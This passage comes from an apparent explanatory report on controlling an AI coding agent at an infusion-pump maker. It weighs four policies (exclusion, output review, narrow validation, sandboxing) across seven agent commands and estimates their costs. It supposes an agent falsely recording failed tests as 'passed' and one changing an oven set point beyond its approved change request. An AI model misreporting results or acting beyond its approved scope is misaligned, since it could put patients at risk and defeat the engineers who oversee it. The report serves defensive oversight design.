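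The exception is when the build folder contains the only copy of a version already running on hospital pumps, because the company may need that exact file to investigate a complaint. The company should therefore store released versions somewhere the agent can't write.

#### Writing the result to a quality record

One of the FDA's examples suggests that this command carries little risk. In it, a manufacturer uses a system that records staff training. A failure would damage the integrity of the records but not foreseeably compromise safety, so the manufacturer doesn't rate the function as high process risk. Its testers still try to break the system, for example by attempting to delete the audit trail.

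Unlike a training record, a record of the pump's test results may be someone's basis for releasing the software. Suppose three tests failed and the agent writes "passed". The person who approves the release will notice the failures if they read the original log, but if they read only the agent's record, the faulty software could reach patients. The FDA doesn't discuss this example, but by its definition, relying on the agent's record alone is a high process risk.

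The company can let the agent draft the entry, then have a person check it against the log, and sign it if necessary, before saving it. An even better option is to have the test program copy the results into the record automatically, which leaves no reason to use an agent.

#### Changing the oven's set point

The agent might be right about the adhesive. The company could also argue that its tests of every finished pump would catch a badly attached sensor. But under the FDA's guidance, such tests only reduce the work of validating the oven's software. They don't show that 85 °C is a good temperature, and adhesive that passes a test today may still fail after a year of use.

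The company can refuse the command without settling this. The approved change request covers a rounding bug, and nobody has analysed how a hotter oven would affect the pump. The agent should report its suspicion to a production engineer, who can investigate it as a separate change.

The company might one day reasonably let a different agent adjust the oven, if it validated that agent for this job alone and the oven's controller enforced safe limits. Having an engineer enter the setting would still fit better with CISA's advice to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved.

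### Where the four answers agree and differ

Applied to the same seven commands, the four answers give these results:

| Command | Keep models out | Check the output | Validate for a narrow job | Rely on conventional checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source | No | Yes, with a full review | Only if the validated job includes dosing code | Yes, if the checks cover every requirement |
| Run unit tests | Not if the results count as evidence | Yes, with an official rerun | Yes, if the job includes testing | Yes, with an official rerun |
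| Delete a build folder | Yes, if the agent can reach nothing critical | Only in a sandbox | Only in a sandbox | Only in a sandbox |
| Install a package | No | Yes, after someone assesses it | Only packages listed for the job | Only packages from the internal store |
| Write to a quality record | No | Yes, if someone checks every entry | Only if this is the validated job | No, a conventional program copies the result |
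| Change the oven's set point | No | No, the oven acts before anyone can check | Only an agent validated for this job | Only if the controller limits it to safe settings |
| Send an update to hospitals | No | No, for the same reason | Only an agent validated for this job | Only if the release system refuses unapproved versions |

Under all four answers, the company should refuse the last two commands, because it has not validated this agent to run ovens or release software and no conventional program limits what the agent can do in either case. All four allow the agent to delete the build folder if the agent can't reach anything important. The company can therefore isolate the agent and remove its access to live equipment without first deciding which answer is right.

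The biggest disagreement is about editing the source code. A strict exclusion would prevent the agent from fixing the pump. The draft Annex 22 could be read as excluding only models that operate in the manufacturing process, in which case the agent may write the fix as long as someone checks it.

Someone who knows how nurses use the pump has to read the requirement as well as the code, even though conventional checks seem to allow the edit. If the requirement is to "round the rate to the nearest unit" and doesn't specify that a unit is 0.1 ml an hour, the original bug and the agent's fix could both pass every automatic check.

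None of the four answers works well for all seven commands. The most sensible policy is to use conventional limits to control what the agent can reach, and to have both people and tools check the code it writes. Validating the agent for a narrow job is worth the effort when it does the same task many times and nobody can check every result. The agent should be excluded from live equipment that could injure someone, unless a separate protection system makes every permitted command safe. No current standard sets out this combination, so a company that adopts it should explain its reasons in its procedures and be ready to defend them to an assessor.

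This policy is more complicated than any one of the answers, and a company could put a command in the wrong group. Classifying the agent by its permissions, as with the FDA's risk classes, makes that mistake less likely.

### What each answer costs

The available figures come from different studies and some are only illustrations, so they support only rough estimates.

**Keeping models out** requires no checks of an agent's work, but the company gives up any gain in speed. He and colleagues found that pull requests doubled at one firm. A company that would otherwise match that increase would produce half as many changes under a ban. It would probably lose no more than that, because the firm in the study had ordered the increase, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work.

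**Checking the output** takes 10 hours a week for 20 pull requests at 30 minutes each, or 20 hours if the number of pull requests doubles. The company can pay for the extra reviewing or let the changes wait and lose much of the speed it gained.

**Validating for a narrow job** requires 3,000 five-minute trials to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes about two and a half hours if 100 copies of the agent share them. Five jobs would take 12.5 hours, and the company would have to repeat the trials for each new version of the model. This is manageable if a program can judge the results. If a person has to judge them at one minute each, judging takes 50 hours per job, or 250 hours for all five.

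**Conventional checks** are the fastest. Taking a snapshot and recording what a command does adds about half a second per command in Caper, or less than two minutes over a session of 200 commands. CARE's rules add almost no delay and would needlessly block about four of the 200 commands, but they miss too many dangerous commands to replace the sandbox. These figures exclude the human review that class C code needs.

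Developers notice delays and may try to avoid slow checks. *Generation and Verification* reports that in the trial at the car parts supplier AUMOVIO, six of eight developers preferred a group of models that included some answering in 15 to 29 seconds over alternatives that took 85 to 94 seconds. The models differed in other ways, so speed may not be the only reason. Even so, adding half a second per command is unlikely to bother anyone who already waits at least 15 seconds for an answer.

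Having an engineer approve every command is worse than any of these options. At one minute each, 200 approvals take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and Anthropic's paid testers still let most of the dangerous commands through.

For the pump, the recommended policy leaves a person to decide whether to merge the edit, whether to install the package and whether to save the record. Reviewing the edit might take 30 minutes, and comparing the record with the log a minute or two. Evaluating the package could easily take longer than both. The engineer should therefore first ask the agent to fix the bug without the package, for example by storing the rate as a whole number of tenths of a millilitre.
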